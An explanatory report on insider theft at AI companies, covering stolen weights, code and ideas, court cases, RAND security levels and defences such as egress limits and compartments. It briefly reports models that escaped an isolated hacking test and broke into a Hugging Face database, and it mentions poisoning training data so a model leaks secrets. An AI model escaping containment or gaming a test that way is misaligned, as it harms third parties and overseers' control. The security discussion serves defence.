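# Insider Theft at AI Companies and the Limits of Response Once a Suspect Has Left the Country

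## What insider risk means at an AI company

Insider risk is the possibility that someone an organisation trusts with access to its systems, premises or information will use that access against it. Governments and banks have long dealt with this risk. It is hard to manage at companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because much of what they own that is worth stealing is information, including source code, design documents, experimental results and the trained models themselves. Copying information leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed until the person responsible is in another country.

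An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access to an organisation, such as an employee, a contractor, or a recent leaver who still has a login or knowledge from the job. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust, and they include people who intend to exploit legitimate access as well as those who already have. Their definition excludes an engineer who loses a laptop on a train. That loss may do the company just as much harm, but the remedy is training and encryption rather than cross-border pursuit.

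Martin and Mercer would extend the word "insider" to AI systems that abuse the access their operators give them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already does this. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its signatories must guard against theft and sabotage by models under the heading of insider threats. But Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving models and malicious staff separately. Their usage is more practical when the remedies are arrest, extradition and sanctions, which work only on people and the firms they run.

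### How it differs from hacking

An outside attacker has to break in, obtain a working login, learn the network's layout, locate the valuable files and get them out, and may trip an alarm at any step. An employee has completed most of these steps within weeks of starting. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US research programme on hidden tampering in AI models, likewise contrasts outsiders, who must get past the security perimeter, with insiders, who begin with legitimate credentials and familiarity with the systems.

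Insiders are harder to detect than hackers. The journalist 林 (2026) reports in *警惕AI資安風險* that Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs AI models for other companies, found in October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. That unauthorised use was itself a sign of the intrusion. Insider theft doesn't produce this sign, because insiders use their own credentials, often to open files their jobs require. A download becomes theft because of its purpose, which access logs don't record. Two engineers may copy the same folder on the same afternoon, one to finish a project and the other to take it to a competitor.

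Companies therefore need defences against theft by their own staff as well as locks and firewalls. An insider-risk programme combines vetting, access rules, monitoring and investigation. Martin and Mercer divide such measures into those that come before an organisation trusts someone, such as screening job applicants, and those that come after, such as continuous monitoring. They think many common practices have little solid evidence behind them, and that the best insiders may never be detected. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also thought this sort of theft was hard to catch without a camera constantly watching employees. In the same article, John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recalled advising smaller companies that had not thought about the problem at all. These are practitioners'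 impressions, and the article is more than two years old, but nobody has published measurements that could replace them.

Insiders and outside hackers can also work together. Delaney and colleagues consider outside hackers mainly as possible partners of an insider, because they think a model used only inside the company is probably no easier to steal from outside than one already on sale. The top level of the five-level security scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND requires a company to withstand the most capable states. A company aiming for that level has to plan for an intelligence service that hacks its systems and recruits its staff at the same time.

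An insider is easier to identify than a hacker. After a hack, investigators may spend months working out who did it and may never identify anyone with evidence that would stand up in court. An insider's employer already has the person's name, home address and payroll records, and often a copy of their passport. The employer and investigators still have to prove what the person did and then reach them, and if the person has gone abroad, reaching them can be much harder than proving the case.

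### What there is to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers, billions of them in a large model, that make a trained AI model work. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model and get its capabilities without doing the research behind them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for security research, makes this point central to its case for better protection. The thief also escapes the developer's control. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, called the safeguards on models with published weights "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Someone who steals a model can bypass its safeguards in the same way, even though the developer never chose to release the weights.

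An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. It may take a long document to explain, or it may be a single sentence that an engineer remembers. Someone who steals one learns a better way to make a model but does not get a working model.

A helpful-only model is an internal version of a model that lacks the refusals built into the public one. Developers keep such versions partly to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only snapshot of its Claude Mythos Preview model in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. Delaney and colleagues argue that these versions substantially increase the potential for misuse by staff. Internal models also tend to be more advanced than public ones. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February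 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

This sort of misuse need not involve copying anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gave a small group of unauthorised users access to the restricted model. By that account, nobody took the weights, and the group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites. Still, the case is a reminder that many people with access to a developer's models are not on its payroll.

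In law, a trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Source code, training recipes, model weights and business plans can all qualify, but a company that lets every employee and visitor read a document will struggle to persuade a court that it was a trade secret. Stealing a trade secret is a crime in the United States. Economic espionage is a more serious crime, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

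### Four kinds of insider

People misuse access for different reasons, and the reason affects both how a company might notice and where the person is likely to go.

- The leaver takes work to a new job or a start-up. Linwei Ding, whom a US court convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, founded an AI company in China in 2023 while Google still employed him.
- The recruited employee joins honestly, and a foreign state or a rival firm wins them over later, with money, a job offer or pressure. Axios described employees whose authoritarian home countries force them into spying.
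- The planted recruit applies for the job in order to steal. The model here is the spy who works for years inside a government office on behalf of a hostile intelligence service.
- The employee with a conviction or a grievance wants to expose, punish or stop the company. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by tampering with its code.

The TrojAI report takes the ByteDance example from a Chinese news source by way of Reuters and notes that information is limited, so the motive is an inference. Resentment is a more likely explanation than profit because sabotage gives the saboteur nothing to sell, though a rival could also pay for it.

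One person can fit more than one of these categories. Ding looks like a leaver, but in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors described him as secretly working for two companies in China while he took Google's files, which is closer to a recruited employee. They later accused him of economic espionage for the same copying. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* recounts that the judge found the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and only the convictions for trade-secret theft survived.

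The categories are still useful to a company because each gives it a different chance to act. Screening before hiring is aimed at planted recruits and does nothing about an employee whom a foreign service approaches three years later. When someone resigns, the company can check what they have copied, but it gets no such prompt from an employee who plans to stay and keep copying. An aggrieved employee may have complained loudly beforehand and may not care about being caught. Someone backed by a foreign government has somewhere to go afterwards, and that government has good reason not to send them back, whereas someone who leaves for a local competitor remains within reach of the local courts.

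Nobody knows how common each kind is. Court records probably overstate the share of employees who steal work when they leave, because they have to use it somewhere and their former employer may notice. A planted recruit who is never detected does not appear in those records.

### What has been stolen so far

No employee of a leading AI developer has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of one of its models. The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

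A later event qualifies their statement. In November 2026 Fireworks confirmed that intruders had gained access to incomplete weights of some of its customers' models, along with datasets and billing records, as 林 reported. The company's first notice, a month earlier, had not mentioned this access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, attributed the first of two intrusions to a well-known criminal group that was after money. He lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the stolen material but does not mention weights. It is unclear whether the intruders obtained anything they could run, and neither account points to an insider.

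Reuters has been slightly less categorical than the scientists. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of one of its stories, reports few known cases of stolen weights rather than none. The story covers a letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to get at their weights. If a member of Congress in his position has to ask, the public count is a poor guide to the true one. The story also mentions the many complaints by OpenAI and Anthropic that Chinese companies "extract" their models. Those complaints are about companies training their own systems on the American models' answers, which requires neither a copy of the weights nor an insider.

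The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A careful insider leaves few signs, and a company that finds some has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Regulators may also prefer discretion, since Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their insider defences to regulators only in a confidential annex, in case the details help malicious staff evade them. However, a stolen model is hard to exploit in complete secrecy, because anyone who sold access to it would expose it to people who might recognise it.

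The publicly known insider cases involve documents, code and recordings. Ding's files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. In the newest case, US prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. OpenAI told reporters it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

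### From access to pursuit

An insider theft that ends abroad has five stages: access, taking, discovery, departure and pursuit. The company has the most control at the access stage, when it decides who may open what. Taking may last an afternoon or a year, and may involve copying files, recording a conversation or remembering information. Discovery can come before or after departure, and the order matters a great deal because an employer that finds the copied files while the suspect is still at work can cut off access, secure the laptop and call the police.

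An employer that discovers a theft a month after the suspect has flown home faces limits of jurisdiction, the legal authority of a state and its courts over a person or a matter. American prosecutors can charge someone in another country, but American police cannot go there and make the arrest. The United States needs extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect by one state to another for trial, and the other state may refuse. Investigators then have to pursue the ties that the suspect or the stolen work still has in other countries, such as a bank account, a customer or a rented server.

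## What an insider can take, and how easily it travels

What an insider takes largely determines how long the theft lasts, what traces it leaves and whether anything has to cross a border. Four kinds of asset matter at an AI company: model weights, source code and documents, algorithmic insights, and the use of models that the company runs only for its own staff. The weights of a large model can take up a million times as much storage as a document worth stealing, and an insight may be smaller still.

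### Model weights

Weights sit on the servers where a company trains, tests and runs its models, and the company can require that they stay there. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites such a rule from RAND's earlier framework for weights. From the second of the framework's five levels upwards, a company keeps weights on servers and never on a laptop or other local device. This prevents thefts that depend on a local copy, such as taking weights from a lost or borrowed laptop.

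Few employees need a model's weights. Most use the model much as customers do, by sending it text and reading the reply. Delaney and colleagues distinguish this ordinary access from two stronger kinds: permission to fine-tune a model (adjust it with further training) and permission to access its weights. They recommend that developers tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind, including those who can access the weights of retired but still highly capable models. A thief could still use an old model, which may get less attention inside the company than the current one.

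An insider can take a model's weights only as a file, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers.

### Source code and documents

Code and documents sit in many more places, including code repositories, shared folders, chat systems, email and staff laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add copies that people tend to forget, such as abandoned code branches and drafts of conference talks.

Most technical staff need some of this material every day, and at a young company one engineer may have access to much of it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential documents from his company laptop to a personal system before resigning to join OpenAI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), Li was one of roughly 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model,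 which gave him broad access to its proprietary information. He did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

Linwei Ding's case is better established, because a jury heard the evidence. Over about a year, Ding moved more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published before the judge threw out the espionage convictions. The pages covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that prosecutors had counted more than 1,000 files. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer.

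A document can also leave as a photograph. In the OpenAI recording case, prosecutors say the phone of the accused engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, held a picture of what appears to be a term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company, with the word "confidential" on it. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports this and his denial that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Photographing a document with a phone sends nothing through the company's network, so network controls cannot stop it. An employee can also remember the main terms of a contract, but hardly anyone could reproduce thousands of lines of code from memory.

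### How long each takes to move

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, would fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter took up one byte. Transferring that file at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

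Two thousand pages of plain text, roughly the volume in Ding's case, come to about 6 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page and take 48 seconds to transfer at the slower rate. The transcript of a half-hour conversation, perhaps 4,500 words, takes about a fifth of a second.

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. If a company limits outgoing traffic from its weight servers to 1 megabit per second, a thief needs about three months of uninterrupted copying to take a one-terabyte model, which gives the company three months to notice. An employee who decides to steal the model two weeks before flying home cannot finish. The exact time depends on how the company stores the model, and at half a byte per parameter, for example, it falls to about 46 days. The limit covers only the network, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the company also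 needs to control physical access to the servers.

The same limit does almost nothing to protect documents. A limit low enough to stop 6 megabytes, about the size of a couple of phone photos, would also stop ordinary work. Ding's two thousand pages over a year average about six pages a day, far too few to stand out by volume. Egress limits protect weights well but do little to protect ideas, which may never pass through the network.

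### Algorithmic insights

As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term, algorithmic insights include ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, run it faster, or get better answers from it. The term excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

These techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. According to the same report, better algorithms halved that requirement about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An insight can also remain useful longer than any one model. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. They would still have needed the computers, data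 and engineers to use it, or a buyer who had them.

#### Why a company cannot lock insights in one place

Insights resist centralisation, in the report's phrase, partly because they can take several forms. A set of weights is one file, and every copy has the same form, but a training recipe may exist at once as code, an internal document and knowledge in the heads of the people who developed it. Someone can steal the code, take the document or get one of those people talking, so guarding any one form leaves the others open. For this reason the report does not match particular insights to particular protections.

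The company cannot simply delete the extra copies of a technique, because people need them to work. Engineers build the technique into software, operations staff keep that software running, and researchers discuss what to try next. Executives may see it on a slide. Each of these people adds a place from which the insight can leak. The company can only reduce the number of such places and protect each one better. This is the idea behind compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their work needs.

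In early 2023, an outside hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), which drew on two people familiar with the incident. An employee with access to the forum could have read the same discussions without breaking into anything.

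Some insights are hard to steal because of their size. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on in conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is compact enough that experts at their workshop thought it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is persuasive for the idea itself, but less so for the knowledge needed to make it work, which often includes lessons from months of failed experiments. However, a departing researcher remembers many of those failures, and knowing what to avoid can save a competitor a great deal of time.

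#### Leaving in speech and memory

The Alfozan case is the clearest recent allegation of an insider taking secrets by recording speech. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September 2026. The Straits Times also reports their claim that he kept transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and renamed by content, and appears to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox. He has pleaded not guilty. In October, his lawyer stressed in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) that he is charged with unlawful recording and that the government had shared no evidence of trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors went further in their November filing, but alleged only that many of the recordings contain discussions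 of what "may be" trade secrets.

Knowledge carried in memory leaves even less evidence. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and may not realise which parts their old company regards as its own. No search of their luggage or laptop can find it. The company may learn of the loss only when a rival's product improves in a familiar way, and even then the rival may have had the same idea independently.

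### How RAND's experts rated the threats

RAND held its workshop on these questions in San Francisco in May 2025 and published the report on 20 July 2026. Ten experts attended in person over two days, and another ten worked through the material in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for past cases.

The experts considered each way of stealing an insight against five classes of attacker. The weakest is roughly one person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, years to work and up to $1 billion. Insiders share the middle class with criminal syndicates because RAND judges that defending against either takes a similar investment. The experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether an attack was feasible and whether a company could reduce the risk. The researchers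 combined these into feasibility and risk-reduction scores from 1 to 5, then compared the two to see where their draft protection levels were too weak or too strong. A high feasibility score therefore reflects agreement that an attack could work, not how often anyone tries it.

The resulting catalogue contains 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, and the researchers added six to cover insights.

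| Category | Methods | Added for insights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Exploiting software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | 0 | Tricking an employee into giving up a login |
| Undermining access control | 2 | 0 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | 0 | Finding a forgotten and less secure copy |
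| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | Tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Bribing an employee or planting a job applicant |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Hiding a recorder in a meeting room |
| Physical access to systems | 9 | 1 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Compromising a supplier that holds company data |

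Participants consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious category. It covers bribery, extortion, seduction, planted applicants, pressure on the organisation itself, former employees and elicitation. Elicitation means using conversation to draw secrets out of someone who doesn't know they are a target. AI researchers are unusually vulnerable to it because they value openness, often meet at conferences and may not know which technical details their employer wants to protect.

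Much of this worry concerns people who mean no harm. An engineer who says too much at a conference dinner has not betrayed anyone, so they do not fit the definition of an insider as someone who misuses access. The company may lose as much as it would to theft, but there is no thief on staff to arrest, and the person who asked the questions may be hard to identify.

The experts also rated several methods as feasible for even the weakest attackers, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods succeed mainly because of the company's own mistakes. Screens are another everyday weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts.

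The weight the ranking deserves depends on which experts produced it. Three of the twenty specialised in human-intelligence attacks, while only one worked in AI research and one in AI safety. Professional background plainly affected some judgements. Experts from the intelligence world mostly thought expensive physical protections were essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. The Ding and Alfozan cases fit the ranking's emphasis on people, but two cases are too few to confirm its order of priority.

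What an insider can reach has probably also changed since the workshop. The report warns that AI coding assistants with access to a whole codebase may reveal restricted code to employees who could not open it themselves. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, according to Anthropic, its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of its internal code in June 2026. Assistants that write that much of the code need wide access, so a company that limits what each employee can open also has to limit what that employee's assistant can open.

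### Harm without theft

An employee can do serious harm with a company's model without taking anything. The employee only needs permission to send requests to the model, which stays on the company's servers. The main concern is helpful-only models, the internal versions without refusals. According to Transformer, researchers who evaluate models often work with these versions as a normal part of their jobs.

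Delaney and colleagues name two main harms an insider could cause besides stealing the weights. The insider could use an internal model to help develop a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. The insider could also sabotage the company's research, for example by corrupting training data or the tests that later models have to pass. Their paper analyses these risks in terms of means, motive and opportunity.

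An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever the internal model adds. The internal model matters to the extent that it helps more than a model anyone can buy. A company can estimate this difference by running controlled experiments or comparing the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff, a check that a helpful-only model fails by design.

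In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, an unrestricted version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer describes this as the models cheating on the test, with no malicious employee behind it. An employee who wanted to carry out such an attack might have had access to the same capability.

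Motive is harder to measure. Companies can report on background checks, security violations and the number of people they have flagged for concern, but Delaney and colleagues accept that even excellent vetting will miss some foreign agents. They assess opportunity by how many people can use models with reduced safeguards, whether the company logs every exchange, and whether it searches the logs for unusual patterns.

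Logs have the same weakness here as they do for file downloads. Staff who test a model's dangerous abilities routinely ask it dangerous questions, so the logs of someone gathering real instructions for a weapon may look much like those of a colleague doing their job. The logs also don't show what the employee later does with the answers outside the system.

Outsiders can see very little of this. California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the largest must report to the state regularly. But the law sets no minimum content for those reports, and companies can file them privately. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on AI legislation, told Transformer, "There's no way to know from the outside." So the lack of public cases of grave misuse is only mildly reassuring.

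A company can end this sort of misuse by closing the employee's account, even after the employee has gone abroad, but it has no similar way to stop the use of a stolen file. Closing the account does not recover what the model has already produced. A set of laboratory instructions or a working piece of attack software is usually small, and travels as easily as Ding's documents did.

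## Limiting what one employee can reach

A company that cannot recover a file taken abroad has to decide beforehand how much each employee can open, copy or carry out. Tighter limits cost money and slow people down, so the company has to decide which thieves it is trying to stop.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes by the people, time and money behind them. It draws on interviews with about thirty experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies.

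| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker after easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
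| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Each attacker class has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each has a matching security level. A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in OC3. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it thought no company could yet reach that level.

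The OC3 figures fit a criminal group better than an employee. An insider usually has far less money and expertise than such a group, but may already have the access that the group would spend months trying to get. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were well below that (Thiergart, 2025). She helps run the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants to make SL5 possible for American companies. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that nobody publishes these figures, and it is now eighteen months old.

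### Vetting and the number of people with access

The first step is vetting. A company at SL3 runs background checks on all its employees and, every six months, extensively screens anyone who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. This can expose a false CV or an undisclosed employer, but it works less well against an applicant with nothing to find. RAND points out that a capable state can train people for sensitive jobs long before it picks a target, because many organisations filter candidates in similar ways. Such an applicant may be better prepared for the screening than an honest one.

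At SL4, people with direct access to the weights go through a reliability programme like the one the US Defense Department runs for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also suggests occasional integrity tests. It is unclear how well these tests predict who will steal, but some forms seem to deter misconduct.

The company can also reduce the number of people it has to trust. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Permissions expire unless renewed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Limiting access leaves recruiters fewer people to approach and investigators fewer people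 to question after a theft, but it does not stop a thief who still has access.

### Controls on the weights themselves

#### Few copies and narrow interfaces

At SL3 a company keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Other controls depend on this one, because guarding a server does little good if a forgotten copy sits somewhere poorly guarded. People make extra copies for convenience. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards.

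Central storage still leaves the question of what authorised researchers can do with the copies. Under SL3 nobody, however trusted, can simply read the file. RAND gives three ways for researchers to work without doing so:

- They can use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a server that limits how much comes back out.
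- They can work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

The review has to be strict because someone could run even a function that returns a single weight repeatedly to get them all. RAND also notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how a model works internally, meet none of these conditions because they give full access to the weights. A company moving to SL3 would therefore have to replace tools that its researchers use every day.

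#### Egress limits

Egress limits make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. RAND gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher, with the number of researchers capped at perhaps 50. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model, and all 50 together would need 20 months.

RAND warns against relying on the full file size in these calculations, because a thief might settle for a compressed copy and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, a lone researcher would still need more than eight years, but the group of 50 would need only two months.

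At SL4 the limit applies to every connection and is enforced by hardware, such as cables with limited capacity. RAND suggests a total of no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, and says the figure needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about the limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

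#### Two-party control

Two-party control stops an employee from acting alone. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The rule fails if the system has an emergency override, if the second person approves whatever a colleague sends, or if the two people are working together.

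A thief who controls two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight, without a willing accomplice. RAND therefore adds a delay at SL4 of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other people have time to see it and object. At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, including authorised staff.

#### Confidential computing

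Encryption normally protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network. The computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an administrator with full control of the machine could copy it then. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the model's weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The key never leaves that area, which runs only code that the company has checked and signed in advance, and that code can output only the model's answers.

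RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use on AI chips and did not protect against someone physically tampering with them. *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the most important areas for progress in 2026, and also called for a tamper-proof device built specially to hold weights. Neither would prevent an authorised employee from asking a helpful-only model for help with an attack, because the model's answer is a permitted output.

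According to the RAND (2024) press release for the study, none of its priority measures was widely used at the time, though companies could have put all of them in place within a year. These included confidential computing, keeping fewer copies of model weights, authorising fewer people to access them, making interfaces safer and running insider-threat programmes.

### Compartments for ideas

Most of these controls work because weights are a large file in a known place. Compartmentalisation is the main protection for insights, which are spread across documents, code and people's heads. At ISL2 it is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3 the company defines its compartments in writing, gives them codenames, lists their members, has members sign separate confidentiality agreements and enforces the boundaries through its login systems.

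ISL4 adds encryption between compartments and uses the operating system to keep them apart, so that even an administrator in one compartment cannot read another's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want no single insider to be able to collect all of the company's insights. Compartments limit the total loss, but they do not protect their contents from their own members, any one of whom could steal a valuable idea that fits in a sentence.

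The table compares what a company has to do at the top three levels for each kind of asset.

| Level | Weights (SL) | Insights (ISL) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A few central copies; work only through approved interfaces; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Sensitivity labels on documents; formal compartments; no personal devices or removable drives; controls on copying text and taking screenshots |
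| 4 | Physically separate storage; output limits in hardware; confidential computing | Encryption between compartments; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; soundproof rooms; limits on foreign travel and remote work |
| 5 | A fully isolated network or tamper-proof devices; nobody works with the system alone | No remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; government-cleared staff or an equivalent; possibly housing on site |

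The measures in the insight column restrict the daily lives of many more people than those in the weight column, which mostly restrict machines and the few staff who work with the weights. At ISL4, staff would have to report certain relationships, let the company review what they publish, and take compulsory holidays so that colleagues could notice anything odd while they were away. They also could not use AI coding assistants that do not run locally, which would be hard for companies whose models now write much of their code.

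The insight levels add to the weight levels rather than replace them, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. A company can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

Some of the physical measures at these levels would not have helped in the OpenAI recording case. Prosecutors allege that the recorder was hidden in toilet paper inside the conference room, so soundproof walls would not have stopped it. Regular searches for hidden devices would have been more likely to help.

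### When a state stands behind the insider

SL3 is meant to protect against an insider with little money or outside expertise. An employee who works for a capable intelligence service has both a staff login and the resources of OC4 or OC5, and a company at SL3 should not expect to stop that employee.

The state can give the employee hacking tools. RAND assumes that leading states hold many software flaws that nobody else knows about, and therefore recommends four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5, compared with two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An employee already has access past some of these layers and can use a flaw supplied by the state to attack the next one.

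Recruitment is also easier than people tend to imagine, because a recruiter doesn't have to admit to working for a foreign government. RAND describes how recruiters can pretend to be someone else and fit their story to the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks the company is too secretive may hear from a supposed campaigner for openness, and one who worries that AI is moving too fast may hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. The employee may never learn who received the files. States can also threaten an employee's relatives, and pay and benefits don't protect against that.

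Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartments as the main defence against planted employees, because a planted employee at an ISL4 company should be able to reach only one area of research. They accept that these employees will still be hard to detect. Government clearance for staff at ISL5 is a more direct defence, though they consider it imperfect.

### What Anthropic promises about insiders

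Anthropic has said publicly which insiders its defences did not cover. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists protecting weights from theft among the standard's aims. That month the company also changed a footnote in the policy that defines the standard. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

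A state-compromised insider is an employee whom a government has recruited or coerced. Few companies could promise to stop one, and it is better to say so. ASL-3's exclusion of other sophisticated insiders matters more. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, so on this point ASL-3 was weaker than SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company's plans include maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. The industry recommendations go much further, stating that once AI can replace a company's entire research staff or greatly speed up progress, even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably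 require controls on everyone, including the chief executive, and security roughly at SL4. It says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations on its own.

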